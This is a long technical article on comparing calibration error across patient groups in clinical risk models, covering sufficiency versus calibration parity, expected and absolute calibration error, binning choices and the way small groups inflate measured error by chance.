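# Comparing calibration error across patient groups in clinical risk models

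## What calibration by group means for a clinical risk model

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's probability of having a condition now, or of having an outcome such as a heart attack within a stated time. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and what happens to the patients. If a model gives a thousand people a risk of 10%, about a hundred of them should have the outcome. A model can be well calibrated for patients overall but badly calibrated for women or for people over 80, so auditors check calibration group by group. Many then reduce each group's result to a single number, a calibration error, and compare the numbers.

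Suppose an auditor finds a calibration error of 0.03 for both women and men in a heart risk model, meaning that predicted and observed risk differ by three percentage points on average in each group. The model could still serve the two groups unequally, because it might underestimate women's risk by three points and overestimate men's by three points. Some women would then miss a treatment that would help them, and some men would take pills for little benefit.

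### Predicted risk and the calibration curve

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability of a later outcome. Both kinds produce a predicted risk, s, between 0 and 1. Checking a predicted risk requires a set of patients, because a single patient either has the outcome, such as a heart attack, or does not. The predicted risk is compared with the outcome frequency, which is the share of the set who have the outcome.

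The calibration curve gives the outcome frequency at each predicted risk. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, write it as c(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s), where S is the predicted risk and Y equals 1 for patients who have the outcome. The model is calibrated if c(s) = s at every s, so that the curve lies on the diagonal. The model underestimates risk where c(s) is greater than s and overestimates it where c(s) is less than s.

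Calibration by group requires the same condition to hold within each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every group a. The left side is group a's calibration curve, c_a(s). The overall curve at s is an average of the group curves, weighted by the number of patients each group has at that predicted risk, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If 500 women and 500 men all get a predicted risk of 10%, and 65 of the women and 35 of the men have the outcome, the overall frequency is 100 in 1,000, which matches the prediction even though the frequency is 13% for women and 7% for men.

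### Why one threshold can mean two risks

Calibration matters in care because doctors act at fixed levels of predicted risk. The best-known US example is prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, to people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. The main cut-offs in the 2019 guideline of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association were ten-year risks of 7.5% and 20%, which bounded what NEJM Journal Watch described as a new "intermediate" category.

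Those cut-offs no longer apply to statins. The 2019 advice on cholesterol repeated a 2018 guideline, which the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced in March 2026. Under the new guideline, a statin is reasonable from a ten-year risk of 3%, recommended from 5%, and recommended at high intensity from 10% (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*). The 7.5% level is still used to decide when to start drugs in patients with stage 1 hypertension, where it refers to the risk of all cardiovascular disease (American Heart Association, *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management*, 2025).

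The statin thresholds fell partly because the model changed. Doctors now use the PREVENT equations instead of the older Pooled Cohort Equations, and Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, puts PREVENT estimates about 40% to 50% lower. A patient who scored 7.5% on the old equations would score roughly 4% on the new ones. Applying the old cut-off to the new scores would have withdrawn statins from many people whose actual risk had not changed. The same mismatch occurs within a single model when its calibration curve differs between groups, but nobody adjusts the cut-off for each group.

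Pfohl and colleagues set out why the true risk is what should decide. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and H the harm of treating a patient who would not. Among patients with predicted risk s, treatment does more good than harm when

c(s) · B > (1 − c(s)) · H, that is, when c(s) > H / (H + B).

If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the right-hand side is 1/20, or 5%. For a calibrated model, c(s) = s, so the doctor can apply the 5% directly to the score. For a miscalibrated model whose curve rises steadily, the right cut-off is the score at which the true risk is 5%. In the auditor's example, a score of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 8% for women and 2% for men, so a doctor who treats everyone with a score of 5% or more is unknowingly applying a different risk threshold to each sex. Treating both from a true risk of 5% would require a cut-off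 score of 2% for women and 8% for men.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) also argue, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, that calibration by group removes an incentive to treat patients with the same score differently. If the same score corresponds to a different true risk in each group, a doctor who knows this has a clear incentive to take a patient's group into account.

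The argument assumes, as Pfohl and colleagues spell out, that the benefits and harms of treatment are the same in each group, that treatment is not scarce, and that recorded outcomes are equally accurate for everyone. The last assumption fails too often. For example, a score can be calibrated for cost in every group and still be wrong about need. Matos and colleagues cite a well-known 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a US model that used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had worse access to care.

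### Sufficiency, calibration by group and calibration parity

Three different demands go by the name of equal calibration, and auditors need to keep them apart.

- **Sufficiency** is the demand that the groups have the same calibration curve: c_a(s) = c_b(s) at every s. The curve need not be the diagonal.
- **Calibration by group** is the demand that each group's curve be correct: c_a(s) = s and c_b(s) = s.
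- **Calibration parity** is the demand that a summary of calibration error, one number per group, be equal or nearly equal across groups.

The literature uses "calibration" loosely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well-calibrated when it has the same calibration curve in each group, which is sufficiency. A footnote in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) notes this usage but reserves "calibration" for the stronger condition. Matos and colleagues collected 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers. Five were based on calibration, and they judged two of these, "equal calibration" and "well calibration", to be vaguely defined.

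Calibration by group implies sufficiency, because if every group's calibration curve lies on the diagonal, the curves are identical. The converse nearly holds. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that a sufficient score becomes calibrated by group after its values are relabelled. If, in every group, 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome, changing that prediction to 30% corrects it for everyone. If the curves differ between groups, no single relabelling can calibrate the score for every group, so the correction has to use the patient's group.

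Calibration parity is a much weaker condition. Here is the auditor's example again, with half of each group at a predicted risk of 4% and half at 6%:

| Group | Observed frequency at predicted 4% | Observed frequency at predicted 6% | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7% | 9% | 3 points |
| Men | 1% | 3% | 3 points |

Parity holds perfectly, but sufficiency fails because the same score corresponds to different event frequencies in women and men. Calibration by group fails in all four cells. With a statin threshold of 5%, women with a score of 4% don't get a firm recommendation although their true risk is 7%, while men with a score of 6% get one although their true risk is 3%.

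Parity can also fail where sufficiency holds. Suppose an older and a younger group have the same calibration curve: the outcome occurs in 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5%, and in 30% of those with a predicted risk of 20%. If half of the older patients but only a tenth of the younger ones have a predicted risk of 20%, and the rest have 5%, the average gap between predicted and observed risk is five percentage points in the older group and one in the younger. An auditor who compared only those averages would report a disparity, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups. The averages differ because a larger share of the older patients have the predicted risk at which the model underestimates. That may well matter to the older patients, but it calls for a different repair than a difference between the curves would.

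Parity guarantees calibration by group only when the error is zero in every group and is computed from the true curves, since the binned estimates described in the next section can miss some errors. Real models never have zero error in every group. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) start from this fact in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* when they ask for similar degrees of miscalibration across groups. Their request is reasonable and explains why auditors want a number, but two groups can be miscalibrated to a similar degree in opposite directions, as the women and men above are.

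### Calibration and discrimination

In statistics, discrimination means a model's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above patients who do not, and has nothing to do with unfair treatment. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

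Petersen and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that neither calibration by group nor correct ranking of patients guarantees the other. A model that gives every patient the average risk of their group is perfectly calibrated by group but gives no information about which patients within a group are at higher risk. A model that gives 0.49 to every patient who will stay well and 0.51 to every patient who will fall ill ranks them perfectly, but its risks are all off by 49 percentage points.

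AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any adjustment that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. Adding three points to every woman's predicted risk would repair the women's calibration in the example above without changing their AUROC. An audit that compares AUROC between women and men, as many do, cannot detect this problem. *Calibration*, an article on predictive algorithms, cites systematic reviews that found researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of models for surgical patients, warns that a model with good discrimination may still give inaccurate absolute risks for specific subgroups.

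Some popular measures, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome), mix the two properties. Petersen and colleagues advise against using the Brier score as a pure measure of either.

### What the incompatibility theorems rule out

Two results from 2016 and 2017 have led many readers to think that calibration by group requires giving up some other kind of fairness. Both grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, though Kleinberg and colleagues also name medical testing as an application. They prove that if outcome rates differ between two groups and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated by group cannot have equal averages across the groups both for patients who have the outcome and for patients who don't. Such a score therefore also fails separation, the stronger condition that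 patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in each group. Chouldechova proves a related result for yes-or-no classifications. If outcome rates differ between two groups but the share of flagged people who have the outcome is the same, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows from the fact that a calibrated score's average in each group equals the group's outcome rate. Suppose two groups have outcome rates of 10% and 20%, and patients with the outcome average a score of 0.40 in both. To keep the overall averages at 0.10 and 0.20, patients without the outcome must average about 0.07 in the first group and 0.15 in the second. When outcome rates differ, both averages can match across groups only if everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also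 prove that a score can roughly meet all the conditions only if the outcome rates are roughly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

Petersen and colleagues point out that a score calibrated by group can feed a decision with equal error rates, although these results are often misread as ruling this out. The theorems apply when the same object, either the score or the decision, must have both properties. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives an example with two groups of 50 people, of whom 40 have the outcome in one group and 10 in the other. A classifier flags everyone with the outcome, and wrongly flags 2 of the 10 others in the first group and 8 of the 40 others in the second. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups and the false negative rate is zero. If each flagged person's score is the frequency of the outcome among those flagged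 in their group, 40/42 or 10/18, and everyone else's score is 0, the score is calibrated by group. In practice, exactly equal error rates are unlikely, because there is no particular reason why both groups should be able to reach the same pair of rates.

Equal ranking ability across groups is a less fragile goal than separation. Petersen and colleagues construct an example with two groups, whose outcome rates are two-thirds and one-third, and a model that gives every patient their true risk. The model is perfectly calibrated in each group and has the same AUROC in both, yet its score violates separation. Forcing the model to satisfy separation would make its risk estimates wrong. Petersen and colleagues therefore reject separation as a requirement for risk scores and ask instead for similar calibration and discrimination in each group.

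## How expected and absolute calibration error are computed and compared across groups

Ideally, an auditor would compare groups by the average distance in each group between patients' predicted risks and the true outcome frequencies at those risks, E|c(S) − S|. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) calls this the true calibration error. The auditor can't calculate it exactly because the calibration curve c(s) is unknown. A model that uses age, blood pressure and laboratory values gives nearly every patient a different score, so a data set may hold only one patient with a predicted risk of 7.31%, too few to estimate the outcome frequency at that risk. The auditor therefore has to pool patients with similar scores, by sorting them into bins or fitting a smooth curve.

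### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across the bins, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. For group a it is

ECE_a = Σ_b (n_ab / n_a) × |p_ab − o_ab|

where n_a is the number of patients in the group, n_ab the number in bin b, p_ab their mean predicted risk, and o_ab the share of them who had the outcome. Some authors also use the name for the true calibration error, but Futami and Fujisawa keep it for the binned estimate.

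Suppose a model has scored 1,000 patients in group A and 200 in group B, and an auditor cuts the predicted risks at 10% and 20% to make three bins.

| Group and bin | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of group | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, up to 10% | 600 | 5% | 4% | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| A, 10% to 20% | 300 | 14% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
| A, over 20% | 100 | 30% | 36% | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
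| B, up to 10% | 100 | 5% | 8% | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| B, 10% to 20% | 60 | 14% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| B, over 20% | 40 | 30% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.021 for group A and 0.037 for group B. Taken alone, these totals suggest that the model is less well calibrated for group B, by 1.6 percentage points.

Counting patients gives the same figures and makes them easier to judge. In group A's lowest bin, the model predicted 30 events (5% of 600) and 24 occurred, a difference of 6. The differences in the middle and top bins were 9 and 6, for a total of 21 in 1,000 patients, or an ECE of 0.021. Group B's differences were 3, 2.4 and 2, for a total of 7.4 in 200 patients, or an ECE of 0.037. Because group B is smaller, one patient's outcome can shift its ECE by 0.005, compared with 0.001 for group A. If 5 of the 100 patients in group B's lowest bin had had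 the outcome instead of 8, its ECE would have been 0.022 and the disparity would have fallen from 0.016 to 0.001.

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, with no weighting. It is 0.06 for group A and 0.05 for group B, so the order reverses and group A looks worse. Both orderings are correct. Group A's six-point gap affects only a tenth of the group, so it adds little to an average. Whether that gap matters to patients depends on the risk threshold at which doctors treat. At a threshold of 5%, doctors will treat everyone in the top bin whether the true risk is 30% or 36%. The harmful gap is then in group B's lowest bin, where some patients with a predicted risk just under 5% may have a true risk nearer 8%. At a threshold of 33%, say for an operation, group A's top bin would be the greater concern.

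### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Auditors usually use either equal-width or equal-mass bins. Equal-width bins span equal ranges of predicted risk, so ten bins would cover 0 to 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on. When the outcome is uncommon, most patients fall in the first bin or two, and the upper bins may be empty. To make equal-mass bins, the auditor sorts patients by predicted risk and divides them into groups of equal size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes 5 or 10 groups of equal size as typical for calibration plots.

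Adaptive calibration error uses bins that each hold the same number of predictions. The bins therefore have equal weight, and the measure is the simple average of their absolute gaps between mean predicted risk and observed event rate. Both the number of bins and their placement can change the result.

Comparing groups also requires deciding whether they should share bins. The example uses the same fixed bin edges for both groups. If the auditor instead cut each group into its own thirds, the top third of group A would be 333 patients, of whom 100 (30%) have a predicted risk over 20%. The top third of group B would be 67 patients, of whom 40 (60%) do, so the two top thirds would cover different risks. Shared edges are the better default because a gap in a given bin then refers to the same range of predicted risk in each group. Their drawback is that a small group may have very few patients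 in some bins, as group B does in its top one.

### Absolute calibration error and the integrated calibration index

Pfohl and colleagues do without bins. To obtain the absolute calibration error, they fit a logistic regression to the test data, with the outcome as the target and the model's own predicted risk, converted to log-odds, as the only input:

log-odds of ĉ(s) = α + β × log-odds of s

An auditor estimates a calibration curve, ĉ(s), and averages the distance |s − ĉ(s)| over the patients. Repeating this procedure within each group gives one calibration error per group.

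They weight the average because the ten-year outcome was unknown for about 82% of the patients in their insurance database, who had started a statin, died or left the plan too soon. They weight each patient with a known outcome by the inverse of the estimated probability of remaining under observation, so that patient also represents similar patients whose outcomes are unknown. The measure can therefore be used when follow-up is incomplete, but it requires a second model to produce the weights.

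The two-group example shows how much the form of the curve affects absolute calibration error. If every patient has the mean predicted risk of their bin, the error is 0.017 for group A and 0.028 for group B, compared with ECEs of 0.021 and 0.037. With only α and β to adjust, the logistic curve cannot pass through all three observed frequencies. In group B, the observed frequencies are 8%, 10% and 25%, but the curve passes through about 7%, 13% and 22%. The gap between predicted risk and the curve is therefore less than 1 point in the middle bin, where the observed gap is 4 points, and almost 8 points in the top bin, where the observed gap is 5. A curve of this form can cross the diagonal only once, so if a model overestimates risk in the middle of the range and underestimates it at both ends, the curve will smooth away much of the error.

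The integrated calibration index (ICI) has the same formula, the average of |s − ĉ(s)| over patients, but estimates ĉ with a more flexible smoother. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) list the common choices as local regression, cubic splines and generalized additive models, whose curves can all bend more than once. They describe the ICI as the area between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by how many patients have each predicted risk. E50 and E90 use the same curve but report the median and 90th percentile of the distances instead of the mean.

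Binned and smoothed measures can agree closely. Van Calster and colleagues calculated both for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women who had surgery. The binned measure, ECE, was 0.091 and the smoothed measure, ICI, was 0.094. After they recalibrated the model to these patients, the values fell to 0.017 and 0.014. The measures can diverge more when calibration is good. In simulated data sets of 1,000 patients, where the predictions were the true probabilities, the ECE averaged 0.033 and the ICI 0.021. Both exceeded zero because random variation in the outcomes creates gaps between predicted and observed risk even for a perfect model.

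Pfohl and colleagues abbreviate absolute calibration error to ACE, which is also the abbreviation for adaptive calibration error. Absolute calibration error is computed from a fitted curve and adaptive calibration error from equal-mass bins, so a reader needs to check an audit's methods before comparing its ACE with other results.

The 2026 review by Matos and colleagues reports criticism of both ECE and absolute calibration error for depending on how the auditor draws the bins. This is true of ECE but not of the version of absolute calibration error the review cites, from Pfohl and colleagues, which has no bins. The criticism may reflect confusion with adaptive calibration error, which does depend on the bins. More broadly, all of these measures depend on how the auditor estimates the calibration curve, whether through the number and edges of the bins, the form of a regression or the settings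 of a smoother. An audit that reports absolute calibration error without saying how the curve was fitted is as incomplete as one that reports ECE without describing the bins.

### From group values to a parity statement

Assessing calibration parity also requires measuring the gap between the group values. The table shows the simplest measures of that gap for the example, with differences and ratios calculated before rounding.

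| | ECE | Maximum calibration error | Absolute calibration error (logistic curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.017 |
| Group B | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| Difference, B minus A | 0.016 | −0.010 | 0.010 |
| Ratio, B to A | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Worst group | B | A | B |

The **difference** in calibration error between groups is in percentage points, which doctors can relate to a treatment threshold. It doesn't show how large a difference matters, and Matos and colleagues warn that numerical discrepancies between groups need not be clinically meaningful. A difference of zero isn't always an improvement, either. If the model's predictions for group A became worse until that group's ECE also reached 0.037, the difference would disappear, but no patient in group B would be better off. The fairness literature calls this levelling down.

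A **ratio** needs a reference group, and it becomes unstable when calibration is good. Errors of 0.002 and 0.006 have a ratio of 3, although they differ by less than half a percentage point. The direction is also easy to misread, because a ratio below 1 is favourable to the group for calibration error but unfavourable for AUROC. For example, Matos and colleagues describe a validation by Byrd and colleagues of a commercial model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. The ratio of AUROC for patients of unknown ethnicity to that of the reference group was 0.93, which means the model performed worse for them.

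With more than two groups, an auditor can report the **largest gap**, which is the highest group value minus the lowest. This gives one figure instead of, for example, the 45 pairwise gaps among ten age and ethnicity groups. The largest gap tends to grow as the auditor adds groups, because more estimates give more chances of an extreme one. The auditor can also report the **worst-group** value, the highest error in any group, which cannot be improved by making another group's predictions worse. Pfohl and colleagues trained some of their models to improve the worst group's AUROC or log-loss (a measure of overall prediction error), but not its calibration error. Both the largest gap and the worst-group value are sensitive to outliers, such as one small group with poor results, as Matos and colleagues caution for the same measures of recall (the share of patients with the outcome that a model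 flags).

Comparing each group's ECE with the ECE of the whole population can make every group look worse than the population they make up. In the example, pooling the 1,200 patients gives 35, 50.4 and 42 predicted events in the three bins, against 32, 57 and 46 observed. The pooled ECE is 13.6/1,200, or 0.011, which is lower than either group's ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel within each bin. This can't happen with log-loss, because its overall value is the patient-weighted average of the group values. Comparing a group with all other patients avoids counting its own patients on both sides, but if those other patients come from several groups, their errors can still cancel. Averaging the other groups' separate ECEs would prevent that.

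Every form of comparison also depends on the bin weights in the ECE. Group B has a larger share of its patients in the top bin than group A, so that bin has more weight in group B's ECE. If group A had group B's distribution of patients across bins, its ECE would be 0.026 instead of 0.021, and the difference between the groups would fall from 0.016 to 0.011. Neither difference is more correct. The original compares the errors that each group's patients experience, while the reweighted one isolates the difference between the calibration curves.

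Pfohl and colleagues estimate uncertainty by drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the test patients), recalculating each measure in every sample, and taking the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. The same method can give an interval for the difference between two groups, but it works badly for calibration errors near zero. Resampling adds noise, which pushes the absolute value up when the true gap is close to zero. For the recalibrated ADNEX model, for example, Van Calster and colleagues report an ECE of 0.017 with a bootstrap interval from 0.019 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate itself.

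An auditor can also compare the groups' calibration curves score by score, without using summary numbers. In the example, the observed frequencies in the two groups are 4% and 8% in the lowest bin, 17% and 10% in the middle bin, and 36% and 25% in the top bin. The groups differ by 4, 7 and 11 points at the same predicted risk, although their ECEs differ by only 1.6 points. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) turn this comparison into a statistical test in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*. They estimate each group's curve by averaging outcomes over patients with nearby scores, then test whether the curves are equal at a fixed set of scores, correcting for multiple tests. Their method also allows for repeated records from the same person, which are common in hospital data.

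DiCiccio and colleagues test for sufficiency, but they point out that it can hold trivially when groups have no scores in common. If a lending model scored every man below 0.5 and every woman above it, sufficiency would hold however wrong the scores were. They therefore also require that a higher score in one group not go with a lower outcome rate than a lower score in another. Clinical models come close to this lack of overlap when age dominates the prediction, because patients under 50 and patients over 80 may have few scores in common.

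### A constant prediction has no calibration error

The model from Petersen and colleagues that gives every patient their group's average risk has zero error on all these measures. In the example, it would give everyone in group A a risk of 11.1% (111 of 1,000 had the outcome) and everyone in group B a risk of 12% (24 of 200). All of a group's patients fall into one bin, where the mean prediction equals the observed frequency. The groups also have perfect calibration parity, because the difference between their errors is zero.

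If doctors used the constant prediction with a treatment threshold of 5%, they would treat everyone, including the 600 patients in group A whose observed frequency was 4%, and with a threshold of 20% they would treat no one, including the 100 patients in group A of whom 36 had the outcome. If every patient is assigned their bin's mean prediction, the original model has an AUROC of about 0.74 in group A and 0.64 in group B, while the constant has 0.5 in both. A developer could also use a constant for only one group. Giving everyone in group B a risk of 12% would cut that group's ECE from 0.037 to zero, and someone auditing only ECE would then conclude that group A was disadvantaged.

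A calibration error should therefore be reported with a measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC in each group. The Brier score also shows that the constant prediction is worse than the original model, because it depends on both calibration and discrimination. The original model has the lower (better) score in group A (0.089 against 0.099) and in group B (0.103 against 0.106).

Matos and colleagues call ECE and absolute calibration error "proper" metrics, citing Van Calster and colleagues. A measure is proper if no wrong model can have a better expected value than the correct probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues call it strictly proper if only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected value, and semi-proper if some wrong models achieve it as well. In their glossary, Matos and colleagues define "proper" in the strict sense. ECE does not meet that definition, because a constant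 prediction can achieve a true calibration error of zero, just as the correct probabilities do.

When estimated from samples of 1,000 patients, ECE is not even semi-proper, because a model that predicts the same risk for every patient can have a lower average ECE than the correct model. Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless list ECE and ICI as strictly proper in their 2024 preprint. They illustrate properness with a simulation of 2,000 data sets of 1,000 patients each, in which they compared the correct model with ten distorted versions of it. The correct model had the lowest average ECE, 0.033, and the distorted versions ranged from 0.036 to 0.470, but none of the ten predicted the same risk for every patient. In that simulation 30.4% of patients had the outcome. A model that predicted 30.4% for everyone would have had an average ECE of about 0.012, provided the software keeps tied scores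 in one bin. That figure is the expected size of the chance error in a single proportion, √(2/π) × √(0.304 × 0.696 / 1,000).

The reason is that ECE and ICI measure only moderate calibration, the condition c(s) = s, which Van Calster and colleagues distinguish from strong calibration. A model is strongly calibrated if the outcome frequency matches the prediction for every combination of patient characteristics, and only then are its probabilities correct. Many models can be moderately calibrated without being strongly calibrated. The constant prediction is the extreme case, and a model that gives patients the average risk of their age band is a more plausible example.

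The abstract of the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), describes a proper measure only as one whose expected value is best for the correct probabilities. The true calibration error and AUROC meet this weaker requirement, so the evidence supports calling them "semi-proper" at most.

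## What the mathematics says about binning

The ECEs of 0.021 for group A and 0.037 for group B came from bins cut at 10% and 20%. Other cuts would have given different figures. Wide bins lower ECE by hiding miscalibration, because overestimated risks for some patients offset underestimated risks for others. Narrow bins raise ECE because they hold few patients, so predicted and observed risk differ by chance even when the model is perfectly calibrated. These chance differences are larger in smaller groups, so two groups' ECEs can differ solely because of group size.

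### Wide bins hide errors that cancel

Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for half the patients in the 0–10% bin and an 8% risk for the other half, but the outcome occurs in 4% of the first half and 6% of the second. The bin's mean prediction and observed frequency are both 5%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. If the auditor splits the bin at 5%, each half has a gap of two percentage points, and the average error for these patients rises from 0 to 0.02. This pattern is common because a model fitted to too few patients tends to predict risks that are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients.

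Splitting a bin never lowers the ECE on a given set of patients. In counts of events, as for groups A and B, bin b contributes |D_b| / n to the ECE, where D_b is predicted minus observed events. If the auditor splits the bin in two, D_b = D₁ + D₂, and

|D₁ + D₂| ≤ |D₁| + |D₂|.

The two new bins therefore contribute at least as much as the old one, and exactly as much when the model errs in the same direction in both. With 100 patients in each half of the example, D₁ = 2 − 4 = −2 and D₂ = 8 − 6 = 2. These sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 4 events in 200 patients, or 0.02.

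Splitting existing bins never lowers the ECE, but using more bins can lower it if some of the old edges disappear. Suppose 600 patients are ordered by predicted risk and divided into six blocks of 100. The model predicts three events too many in the first, third and fifth blocks and three too few in the others. Two bins of three blocks each give an ECE of 6/600, or 0.01. Three bins of two blocks each give zero, and six bins give 0.03. The ECE could also fall when an auditor moves from ten bins to fifteen, since most of the old edges disappear.

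The rule also fixes the lowest and highest values that any binning can give. With a single bin, the ECE is the absolute difference between the group's mean predicted risk and its outcome frequency, which is calibration-in-the-large without its sign. At the other extreme, every patient has a separate bin, and the ECE is the average distance between the predicted risk and an outcome of 0 or 1. If the model is perfectly calibrated and a patient's risk is p, that distance is 1 − p with probability p, and p with probability 1 − p. The average is

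p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is 0.18 at a risk of 10%. A model that told the same patients their risk was zero would score better, at 0.10. Very fine bins mostly reflect how unpredictable individual outcomes are.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error is never higher than the true calibration error, whatever the bins. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49, because the model's underestimates in half of each bin cancel its overestimates in the other half. When they tested an image classifier on 25,000 images, its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Some of the increase may be noise, because chance also raises the measured error as the number of bins grows.

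The worst case needs a calibration curve that swings up and down inside every bin, which is implausible for a model built on age and blood pressure. When the curve is smoother, binning can hide less error. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that the hidden error is at most the width of the widest bin times the fastest rate at which the gap between true and predicted risk changes with the score. In the example above, the gap changes by four points between scores of 2% and 8%, a rate of two-thirds. If it changes no faster elsewhere, a ten-point bin can hide at most 0.067, and here it hid 0.02. The hidden error becomes variation in true risk among patients in the same bin. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, show that binning inflates this variation.

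### Small groups look worse by chance

Let e be the true gap between observed and predicted risk in a bin, and σ the standard error of the estimated gap, which is the typical size of its chance error. The estimate falls roughly in a bell curve around e. If e is zero, half of the estimates are negative, and taking absolute values folds them onto the positive side, so that their average is above zero. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give the average of the folded curve:

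σ√(2/π) · exp(−e²/2σ²) + e · [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At e = 0 this is 0.80σ. The excess over the true gap shrinks to 0.17σ when the gap is one standard error and to 0.02σ when it is two. In one of their examples, a true gap of 1.0 point comes out at 2.5 points on average, while a gap of 4.5 points comes out at 4.7. The inflation is therefore worst where calibration is good, a pattern that Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, also found in simulations.

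The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model follows directly. Suppose a group has n patients, all with risks near p, in K equal-mass bins. Each bin holds n/K patients, so the standard error of its observed frequency is √(K p(1 − p)/n). The average absolute gap is 0.80 times that in every bin, and the bins have equal weight, so

ECE ≈ 0.80 × √(K p(1 − p)/n).

The true calibration error is zero throughout this table, which uses a risk of 10%.

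| Number of bins | Expected ECE, 500 patients | Expected ECE, 10,000 patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.037 |

With ten bins, an auditor would report a calibration error 2.6 percentage points higher in the smaller group, although the model is perfectly calibrated in both. This sample-size bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so a group 20 times larger has a chance ECE about 4.5 times smaller. With ten bins and a risk of 10%, the chance ECE falls to 0.01 at about 5,700 patients. The formula is accurate even in small bins. With 20 bins and 500 patients, each bin has 25 patients and only 2.5 expected events, yet the formula gives 0.048, close to the 0.049 from an exact binomial calculation. It fails only near the limit of one patient per bin, where it gives 0.24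 and the correct value is 0.18.

If the model were perfectly calibrated for both groups, with the same bins and mean predictions, the expected ECE would be about 0.013 for the 1,000 patients in group A and 0.031 for the 200 in group B. The expected difference of 0.018 is slightly larger than the observed difference of 0.016, so the groups' sizes alone could account for group B's higher ECE. The model may still be poorly calibrated for group B, but 200 patients are too few to tell.

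Comparing groups is even harder when the model is miscalibrated. Suppose its predictions are off by two percentage points in each of ten bins, in both groups. The expected ECE is 0.020 for the group of 10,000 and 0.038 for the group of 500. A perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of 0.034 in the small group, and the difference of 0.004 is only half the usual sample-to-sample variation of about 0.008. ECE can also rank the groups in the wrong order. If the model is perfectly calibrated for the small group and off by two points for the large one, the small group still has the higher expected ECE, 0.034 against 0.020, and an auditor would try to fix the wrong group's predictions.

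Squared gaps are also overestimated in small groups, because the average of the squared estimate is e² + σ². The excess is σ² whatever the true gap, so it is easier to subtract than the excess in the absolute value. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the squared version is still biased in finite samples, and that the bias becomes negligible only when the number of bins is small relative to the number of patients.

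### How many bins a group can support

An ECE from a sample can be too high because of chance or too low because of cancellation. Futami and Fujisawa show that it is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true calibration error, even on average. For K equal-width bins, they prove that its expected distance from the true error is at most

(1 + L)/K + √(2K ln 2 / n),

where L is the steepest slope of the calibration curve. The first term is the effect of pooling and falls as bins are added, while the second is the effect of chance and rises. The K that minimizes the sum grows with the cube root of n, and the minimum itself shrinks with the cube root of n. Halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many patients.

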